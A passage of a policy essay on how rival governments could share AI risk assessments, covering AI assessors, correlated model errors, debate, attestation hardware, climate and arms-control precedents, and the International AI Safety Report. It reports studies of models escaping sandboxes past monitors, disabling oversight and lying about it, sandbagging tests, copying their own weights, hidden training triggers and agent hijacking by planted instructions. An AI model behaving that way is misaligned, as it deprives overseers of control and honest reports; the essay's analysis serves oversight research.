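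A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how it reached an answer. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned that auditing and monitoring could become harder. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported measurements. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

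凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives some of the figures. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted got past a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of runs. Reviewers would rely on the same kind of monitoring to check an assessor, although an assessor has no need to escape.

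Finally, an AI assessor would be reporting on AI, and a high estimate could cost its maker a great deal of money and perhaps decide whether developers replace the model or keep running it. There is little direct evidence on whether this distorts a model's estimates. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) offers a little indirect evidence that models don't favour other AIs. Across 24 models, the odds of refusing to help someone gain power or take it from others roughly doubled when the requester claimed to be an AI agent. Those were single replies with the models' reasoning switched off, which is very different from writing a report on whether to halt AI research. Rivals could test for bias directly by giving the assessor the same test results and incident reports several times, attributed to its own maker's model, a rival's model and an invented technology unrelated to AI, and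 comparing the estimates.

### Two models and one answer

In the simplest design, each government runs its own model on the same evidence and the two compare answers, so neither side's bias or sabotage can produce an agreed answer by itself. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two models has a 10 percent chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, such as whether a planned training run crosses an agreed danger line. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. If they always fail together, both are wrong 10 percent of the time, and the second model adds nothing. In between, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their errors.

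| Correlation between errors (r) | Both wrong | Models disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The third column is easy to misread because officials may take it as a good sign when two models never disagree. Models that are each wrong a tenth of the time should disagree fairly often, and if they don't, their errors probably have a common source.

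Adding models helps only with errors they don't share. Suppose a flaw in the common evidence misleads every model 5 percent of the time, and each model's own mistakes bring its total error rate to 10 percent. Two models would then both be wrong about 5.3 percent of the time, and ten models would all be wrong about 5.0 percent of the time.

Measurements suggest that different models often make the same errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for an assessor because governments would naturally pick the best models available.

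Models from rival countries can also share a political slant. Martorell and colleagues tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models, and both groups were somewhat more willing to help others take power from Americans than the reverse. The effect was small, with raw refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points in the main comparison between the two blocs, but comparing an American model with a Chinese one would not have revealed it.

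The models overlap partly because they learn from much the same text. Another reason may be distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's V3 often identifies itself as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and cited the committee's earlier finding that DeepSeek had very probably distilled OpenAI's models. The witness and the committee both favour a hard line on China, but if they are right, some of a Chinese model's agreement with an American one comes from training on the American model's outputs.

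Opposite slants would be much less of a problem. If an American model tended to exaggerate the danger from Chinese laboratories and a Chinese model tended to play it down, an estimate they agreed on would deserve more confidence than if their errors were merely independent. Carl Shulman's rival political camps are a case of this. The results of Bladon and Bent point toward opposite slants and those of Martorell and colleagues point away from them, so it would be safer to measure how much the errors of the particular models chosen overlap. On 200 past questions with known answers, two models that are each wrong a tenth of the time would both fail on about two if their errors were independent and on about 11 if the correlation were 0.5. That difference is big enough to notice, though the test covers only the kind of question that has already had an answer.

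### Arguing before judges

When the two models disagree, they could debate the point in front of judges from both countries, since a false claim may be easier to attack than to defend. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they could not read. They were right 88 percent of the time after following a debate between two AI models that had read it, compared with 60 percent without help.

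Unlike the answer to a question about a story, though, the probability of losing control of AI isn't written in any document. Debate would probably work best on narrower disputes, such as whether a cited experiment showed a model evading its monitor. It also cannot catch an error that both models share, because neither will raise it.

The persuasion results suggest some rules for such a debate. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human-length messages at human speed, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Judges could impose the same limits and give their staff a day to check every claim, which is enough time for 12 claims but might not be for 37 in each exchange.

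The judges have loyalties too, and if three judges from each country all vote for their own side's model, the debate has settled nothing. The parties could let a finding stand only when a majority of each country's judges accept it. Few findings would pass, but each would have the support of judges who had voted against their own country's model, and their governments would find it hard to dismiss.

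### A model built together, or one open to everybody

Rivals could also train one assessor jointly. Each side would contribute data, watch the training and keep a copy of the result. But building a leading model from scratch would mean sharing the technology, as in the Institute for Law & AI's joint laboratory. They could share less by taking an existing open base model and doing only the post-training together. If Bladon and Bent are right about where slant enters, post-training is the stage both sides most need to watch.

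Evidence conflicts on whether joint post-training could clean up a model that one side had made. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes research that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a model distilled from one of DeepSeek's answered frankly about the detention of Uyghurs, when DeepSeek's own model had denied there was evidence for it. A trigger that one side had hidden in its share of the data would be harder to deal with than censorship, which developers can see, because the other side might never learn that the trigger was there.

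If the assessor is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, rivals can check its answers themselves. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American agency CAISI downloaded a Chinese company's model, ran it on its own servers rather than through the company's service, and reproduced the company's published scores on two benchmarks. A Chinese laboratory could likewise rerun a published assessment with the same model, evidence and settings to check that they produce the published estimate. It could then change an assumption to see how the estimate changes.

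Nobody can find a trigger in an open model just by reading its billions of weights, although the teams in Anthropic's exercise did much better with access to the weights or the training data than without. Open models are also less capable than the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release in June 2026, and CAISI rated it about equal to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. An open assessor would therefore often be estimating the danger of systems more capable than itself.

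If the assessor is open, a party supplying evidence could also test different wordings on a private copy until the estimate moved the way it wanted. It could also hide instructions to the model inside a document, an attack known as agent hijacking. NIST found agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow such instructions. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack, but custom-made attacks broke it sooner than they broke closed American models. The parties could make it harder to test evidence in advance by submitting all of it before drawing the assessor at random from an agreed list.

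### A sealed machine that reads secrets

Some of the best evidence is secret, and none of these designs solves that problem. The usual solution is an intermediary that both sides trust, but Washington and Beijing have no such person or institution. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a capable AI model could be the intermediary. It would run in an environment that limits its inputs and outputs, and it would keep no memory afterwards.

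Forethought describes how an AI auditor might help one organisation prove something about its work to another. The two jointly hire the auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. It goes through all of the first organisation's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. In its report, it gives its conclusions and states how satisfied it is that it had full access and that nobody tried to mislead it. Both organisations get the report, and the auditor's servers delete the data.

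An auditor's report can leak secrets. Suppose the auditor will say whether a model's training used more than a given amount of computing power. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so 20 well-chosen questions can single out one value among about a million. The parties would need to fix the questions in advance and limit their number.

Both sides also need proof that the machine is running the auditor they agreed on, which a chip can provide through a process called attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single digit, and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the agreed version. Commercial processors already offer a form of this, usually under the name confidential computing.

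Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a stronger version for AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the "guarantee processor", that can see everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys. Many devices could combine their records to support a claim such as "this model used less than a given amount of computing in training" without revealing the actual amount. They could also run a test on a secret model and release only the score. The design would be open so that every government could inspect it. The same chips could help check that a halt is being kept.

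Secure hardware has a poor record against determined attackers. Researchers have repeatedly recovered secrets from commercial secure processors by timing their operations, measuring their power use, exploiting design errors, or attaching equipment to the memory of a machine in their possession. An attacker who extracts the signing key can produce convincing attestations for an unsealed machine. Manufacturers usually don't guarantee security against someone with physical access, which a government hosting the machine has. A Chinese official would also have to trust that the American firm that designed the chip had kept no copy of the key.

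Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and that all the parties would have to monitor the supply chain, but they remain confident that some version is feasible. Forethought suggests starting modestly, by working out how to show two parties exactly what code is running on a computer in the room with them. The choice of room and country is a political question.

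### Proving that it ran and proving that it is right

Attestation can establish that a particular model, with particular weights, read particular files and produced a particular answer, but not that the answer is correct. If the model has a slant or a hidden trigger, the fingerprint covers that flaw too, and attestation proves only that the flawed model ran unaltered. False data also get a valid signature.

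This matters most when the evidence is a test of a rival's secret model. A developer could train the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and the sealed machine would then certify a low score. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust against this a very difficult open problem. The hardware could in principle verify that no such training took place, but doing so without exposing the developer's methods is also very hard. Models that recognise tests could also score misleadingly low without any deception by the developer. A host could also give the auditor an entire fake archive, which is presumably why Forethought lists a system that tries to detect counterfeit environments among the first things to build.

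| Design | What each side can establish | What remains open | Access to secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side runs its own model | Neither side's slant or sabotage produced the agreed answer alone | Errors the two models share | Each model sees only its own side's |
| Rival models argue before judges | The other side's best objections got a hearing | Flaws that neither model raises, and judges who are loyal or easily persuaded | Only what the judges may see |
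| A jointly trained model | Both sides chose the data and watched the training | Triggers hidden in either side's data, and mistakes common to both | Only if both allow it |
| An open model that anyone can rerun | The published answer follows from the published model and evidence | What the weights contain, and rehearsed manipulation | None in the shared run |
| A sealed model with attestation | The agreed model read the files and released only its findings | Whether the model and the files are honest, and flaws in the hardware | Yes |

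The designs work better together than alone. Rivals could begin with public evidence, which each side would assess with its own model and with an open model that both can rerun. They would hold debates only over the points where the answers differ. Sealed hardware could then handle the few questions that depend on secrets, preferably running one model from each side so that a hidden trigger in one model couldn't decide the result. Combining the designs costs more than using any one of them, but the parties could do it in stages, and the first stages need no new hardware.

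Before relying on an assessment, the two sides could test whether they can fool each other. Each could rig ten copies of an open model, mix them with ten untouched ones, and challenge the other to pick out the rigged copies. If American testers found seven of the ten that Chinese engineers had rigged, and the Chinese testers did about as well, both governments would have a detection rate they had measured themselves. Joint testing has some precedent among allies. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model that the two institutes examined together. Between rivals, each side would probably hold back its best tricks, so the measured rate would be an upper limit on what the testers could catch in a real assessment.

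## How rival governments came to accept shared technical findings before AI

Governments that distrusted one another have accepted shared findings on climate change, seabed mining, acid rain and nuclear tests. Each time, officials had to decide whether to believe experts whom a rival might have influenced.

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues studied why some assessments change decisions and many don't. In 2003 they argued that the people an assessment is meant to persuade must see it as relevant to a choice they face, scientifically credible, and legitimate, meaning that its makers treated everyone's interests and views fairly. Efforts to strengthen one quality often weaken another. If governments can edit a report, for example, they may find it more legitimate while scientists find it less credible.

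### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the most elaborate attempt to secure all three. Its members are countries. Volunteer scientists assess published research for it, and it does no research of its own. The bodies that now assess AI for governments borrow parts of its method.

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, timetable and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected officials chooses among the nominees. Each author team should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more.

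The authors must describe differing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts usually have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft, with each government sending a single set of comments. After the panel accepts the report, it publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see how the authors handled an objection.

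Governments accept the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing it line by line. They approve the much shorter summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors advise on whether each change fits the underlying chapters. If the approved summary and a chapter differ, the authors may revise the chapter to match.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the approval sessions, which usually last a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country while the authors answer them from a podium. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they talk to the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, they move to a separate meeting with two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence may come back with new wording, or governments may delete it or record their disagreement. They signal agreement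 by not asking to speak.

The authors also have some power, because changing a finding without their consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 report, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached a compromise the next day.

### Why approval makes findings hard to disown

In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reminded world leaders that their own governments had approved its latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". According to De Pryck, governments are generally expected not to question an approved statement in other negotiations. Each delegation accepts a statement by not objecting to it in front of the others, which comes close to the open, joint endorsement that a shared AI risk assessment would need.

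In October 2018, governments met in South Korea to approve the summary of a special report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia held out until it faced being named as the only country blocking the summary, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. The United States approved the summary but had the minutes record that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings.

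Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The State Department explained that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. Saudi Arabia's negotiator, Ayman Shasly, told Carbon Brief that the four had been ready to adopt an agreed text and that the small island states had objected. The text the islands refused merely noted the report.

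The final decision welcomed only the report's "timely completion", according to Eco-Business' *COP24 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Katowice*. In June 2019, countries thanked the scientists and agreed that the report "reflects the best available science" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 27 June 2019*, 2019).

Approval made the findings harder, though not impossible, to reject. The United States had to file a disclaimer and then argue in public over the choice of a verb. But approval did little to make anyone act. Ronny Jumeau, a negotiator for Seychelles, complained during the Katowice talks that "people are negotiating as if the 1.5 report never came out".

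### What approval costs

The panel's work has slowed with almost every cycle. The dates below come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the dispute over the next reports.

| Cycle | Began | Time taken to agree the timetable | Time from start to final synthesis report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | 7 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | 1 year 4 months | 3 years 10 months |
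| Third | September 1997 | 1 year 1 month | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | 1 year 8 months | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | 1 year 5 months | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | 1 year 11 months | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | Not agreed after more than 3 years | Due in 2029 |

The pandemic and an unusual number of special reports lengthened the sixth cycle, so the trend is not all due to governments.

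Approval also affects what the summary contains. De Pryck notes that authors may censor themselves to avoid a government's known objections, and that governments may add vague terms and caveats until a statement is too general to use. In 2014 some governments objected to a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both were relevant to the coming Paris negotiations. Frustrated authors suggested the document had become a summary by policymakers.

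The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) decides by consensus, so a few governments can delay its decisions. Many countries want all three main reports, on climate science, impacts and ways to cut emissions, to appear in 2028. The reports could then inform the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends that November. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued most loudly for publishing the reports on impacts and emissions later. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, also lists China among the countries resisting the faster schedule.

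Those who want a slower schedule say that developing countries have fewer resources and need more time to publish research and review drafts. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the concerns about inclusion were legitimate. Obstruction is hard to deal with because a government that dislikes the likely findings can use a procedural argument that others make sincerely.

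By October 2026 the two sides were not far apart. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four remaining options, which would publish the last of the three reports between September 2028 and July 2029. Governments failed to agree for the sixth session in a row, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reports that they also left the panel without a budget for the rest of the cycle. In November, scientists working on the reports warned of the funding shortage in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

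Governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget on 4 December but deferred talks on the AR7 timeline until they meet in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's climate science group, called the panel's announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

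A ten-month disagreement over a publication date would do far more damage in AI, because several generations of models could be released in that time. Rivals who want regular assessments would do well to agree at the start on dates, funding, and a rule that no single party can stop publication.

### Where the United States stands now

The United States has largely left the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate treaty (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The administration called the bodies "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful" (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026).

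According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal, the panel has no formal exit process. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a government leaves by staying away. The United States had already started to do so, missing a full session in March 2025 for the first time since 1988 and another that October. It also paid nothing that year, after providing about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history.

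The US government nominated no authors for the current reports, but 55 of the authors work at American institutions, and universities and charities have raised money for their travel, so scientists can evidently carry on without their government. A shared assessment of AI would lose most of its purpose without the US government's participation, because many of the leading developers are based in the United States. A government that took no part in approving a report can also disown it much more easily than in 2018.

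### The MIT mining model

In the 1970s, the UN talks on the law of the sea stalled over nodules, lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. Companies from rich countries hoped to mine them. Developing countries regarded them as the common property of humanity and wanted a large share of the revenue. Nobody knew how much revenue there would be, because nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially.

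In 1978, a team led by J. D. Nyhart at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a computer model of a hypothetical mining venture. The model estimated the venture's costs, income and return on investment. Delegates could propose fees and royalties and see what return the company would have left.

Delegates from developing countries were suspicious of the model because it came from an American university and had American public funding. The MIT team answered their questions in person at informal seminars, some organised by Quaker and Methodist groups. The team explained its assumptions and tried out different proposals. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who chaired the talks on payments, then used the model to compare offers.

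Such a model can show, for example, how changing the timing of payments could benefit both sides. In a hypothetical case, a company needs a return of 15 percent a year and an international fund would accept 5 percent. A $60 million fee on signing is then equivalent to a payment ten years later of about $243 million for the company and about $98 million for the fund. Both would be better off replacing the fee with a payment in ten years of any amount between those two, which is hard to see when they are only arguing over whether the fee should be higher or lower.

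Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, argues that computer models can suggest agreements that benefit all sides if negotiators see the models as independent and credible. The models can also let a delegate be "convinced" by a calculation without "conceding" to an opponent. This would help a government that wanted to slow its AI programme without appearing to give in to a rival.

The delegates agreed on a detailed scheme that let a company pay either royalties alone or lower royalties plus a share of its profits that rose with its return on investment. But the United States abruptly rejected the treaty, as Sebenius recounts in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*. The Reagan administration's objections included limits on production and a requirement that companies transfer technology, and better estimates of mining profits could not settle either dispute. Broadus and Hoagland (1984)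 observed that the prospects for seabed mining were deteriorating at the same time.

A further agreement in 1994, which Kikugawa (2009) discusses, brought most industrial countries into the treaty and dropped the payment scheme. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash.

After the scheme ended, the International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created, hired MIT again to model payments from mining. *Report to the International Seabed Authority* (Kirchain, Roth and colleagues, 2020) updated that work after governments, companies and others had commented on its assumptions.

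### The acid-rain model

Sulphur from one country's power stations falls as acid rain on another's lakes and forests. In 1985 governments from both sides of the Cold War signed a protocol that required each to cut its sulphur emissions, or their flow across its borders, by 30 percent, regardless of how much damage those emissions caused. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

Scientists at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, were meanwhile building a model called RAINS. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded the institute in 1972 so that researchers from East and West could work together. RAINS started with each country's energy use and calculated its sulphur emissions, where the wind would carry them, and how much would land on each part of Europe. It compared these amounts with the critical load, the most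 sulphur an ecosystem can absorb without lasting harm. It could then search for the cheapest set of national cuts that met a chosen target.

The cheapest set of emission cuts required far more of some countries than of others, and a government that disliked its share could blame the data. The modellers therefore asked governments to check the figures for their own countries. Delegations could also run RAINS on an ordinary personal computer. Negotiators compared it with models from Imperial College London and the Stockholm Environment Institute. All three gave broadly similar results, which made it difficult to dismiss RAINS as the product of a single institute.

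The protocol signed in Oslo in 1994 gave each country its own target. The general aim was to close 60 percent of the gap between sulphur deposition and the critical load. Britain, which had refused the flat cut, promised to reduce its emissions by 80 percent from their 1980 level, and Spain promised 35 percent. The deadlines came from negotiation rather than from the model. Its calculations assumed that the cuts would be in place by 2000, but Britain negotiated ten more years. The United States did not sign this protocol either.

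### The seismologists

Nuclear testing is the closest of these cases to AI because the rivals had military reasons to distrust each other. Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed within weeks that a network of about 170 land stations, plus some ships, could monitor a test ban. That autumn, the United States tested bombs underground and recorded weaker signals than the experts had assumed. The new data suggested that the network was inadequate, but when the United States presented them in January 1959, Soviet negotiators saw an attempt to back out of an agreed finding.

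In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. Under Swedish chairmen, seismologists from the Soviet Union, the United States and many other countries designed a worldwide system for exchanging recordings of earthquakes and explosions. Their mandate excluded the political question of whether the system would be good enough to police a nuclear test ban.

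For years the Soviet Union was reluctant to share full recordings from its stations and preferred to exchange only summary measurements. The Reagan administration doubted that anyone could verify a ban and wanted to keep testing. The group responded with rehearsals, and in 1991 stations in more than 30 countries sent recordings to centres in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra, which processed them in parallel. Such rehearsals are convincing because an earthquake shakes instruments in many countries at once, so a state that altered its recordings would risk contradicting everyone else's.

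By the time the disarmament conference began negotiating a ban in 1994, the group had a design and was preparing a full-scale trial. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted a network of 50 main and 120 supporting seismic stations, along with other kinds of sensors. The system has since detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

The group's work did not make governments want a ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held separate talks on a ban from 1977 to 1980 but reached no agreement, and more than a decade passed before the conference began negotiating. The treaty has not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

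### What made people believe the findings

Governments seem to have cared less about whether findings came from a neutral source than about whether they could question the work. MIT was the least neutral of the three sources, but it won over delegates by answering their questions and running their proposals through its model. The Vienna institute, which both superpowers had helped to found, still needed corrections from governments and a comparison with other models. This is encouraging for AI, since any capable assessor will probably come from a country or company that somebody distrusts.

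The relevance of technical findings depended on timing. The acid-rain model was ready when the 1985 protocol needed replacing, and the MIT model appeared when negotiators were stuck on numbers. The seismologists' system had almost no political use until governments wanted a ban, and then having it ready saved time. The climate panel's reports could miss the stocktake because the governments that give them legitimacy can't agree on a date. Cash and colleagues described this kind of trade-off between legitimacy and relevance.

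The 1958 experts failed even though they came from both sides and were answering a question governments had asked. Their finding lost credibility when one side produced new data and the two sides had no agreed way to take it into account. In AI, new data arrives every month, so rivals would need a rule for revising assessments before the first assessment appears.

These examples make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is. People often judge whether an assessment was relevant, credible and legitimate after they know whether it succeeded, which makes it easy to find all three qualities in any success. Historians are also more likely to write about models that negotiators used than about those they ignored. The three qualities help to explain why people accept a finding, but not what they do afterwards. For example, the Reagan administration would still have objected to the treaty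 even if it had trusted every figure in the MIT model.

### How AI differs

In these cases, the way sulphur travels and rock carries vibrations did not change during the negotiations, so a model begun in 1983 could still be useful in 1994. AI assessments, by contrast, deal with systems that developers replace every few months, and one of those systems may itself do the assessing.

The military stakes were also smaller than with AI, at least for seabed mining and acid rain, where the disputes were mostly about money. Nuclear testing was an exception, but seismologists could detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away without learning how the bomb worked. Much of the best evidence on AI danger is inside a developer's own systems, and sharing it could reveal methods a rival wants.

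The last difference is that people could inspect the older models. An engineer from a suspicious delegation could read the MIT or acid-rain model line by line, find the assumption about fuel prices, change it and see why the result changed. Nobody can read a neural network's billions of weights that way. Rivals could keep part of this advantage by having AI systems estimate the inputs, such as the chance that a particular safety method fails, and combining them in a short, ordinary program that both sides can read. A delegation that doubted the result could then at least find the estimate it disagreed with.

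## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Two groups of scientists already assess AI for many governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The other is a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Neither needs governments to approve its text, so both work much faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which does. The drawback is that a government can ignore their findings without explaining why.

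### A report that governments comment on

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first major meeting of governments on the risks of the most advanced AI, at Bletchley Park. According to China Daily, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised possible catastrophic risks and promised cooperation on assessing them. The governments also wanted a common scientific account of the technology, so Britain commissioned one. The UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to the sustainable-development group IISD.

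Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. That October, Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication, and the team began to issue short "Key Updates". The October update covered new capabilities, and another, which Bengio introduced in November, covered how companies and governments were managing the risks. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

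According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists review early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to an advisory panel and to senior scientists, civil-society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominate one member of the panel. The advisers give only technical comments, and the writers decide which to use. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

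China nominated an adviser to the report, two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers, and one of the writers works for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. The United States backed the 2025 edition but is not listed as a backer of the 2026 edition. Bengio has said that American officials commented on drafts and then declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were pulling back from international bodies. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the 2026 edition, so it kept much of its American expertise.

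### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the access to do harm.

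Based on evidence published before December 2025, the International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving at several of them. In one laboratory study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. One model copied files to a new server after researchers told it the files were its own code and weights. However, AI agents at the time lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

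Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several of these concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". But experts still disagreed about the danger despite the evidence. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite think AI could plausibly cause human extinction, while others think it will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

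The International AI Safety Report gives no probability for loss of control. It also says it is hard to tell at what level of ability a model would become dangerous enough to justify compulsory safeguards. Even if governments agreed on a level, interactions between several abilities might make it hard to tell when a model had reached it. This kind of uncertainty undid cooperation in the laboratory games. Two governments that both accepted the 2026 edition would share an account of the evidence but could still disagree about whether the next training run was safe.

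The section on future capabilities is similarly open to interpretation. It presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress than today's. A government that wants to race can plan for the slow scenario, and its rival cannot cite a finding in the report that rules that scenario out.

Even an annual report goes out of date quickly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel later cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, agents would be able to complete tasks three to eight times as long by the next edition.

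### How the UN panel got its independence

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments at which the panel presents its annual report. The panel can also publish shorter thematic briefs.

Governments had argued over how much influence they should keep over the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* is an account by Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a bigger part in nominating its members. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance and to limit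 the influence of the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and money.

The richer countries largely got their way. The UN Secretary-General recommends the 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, and Oweke writes that they adopted a vague resolution out of expediency. The resolution does not say how the panel should settle its own procedures.

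According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence. Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should mistake that flexibility for giving up its priorities.

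The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the members and the United States demanded a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to any attempt to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

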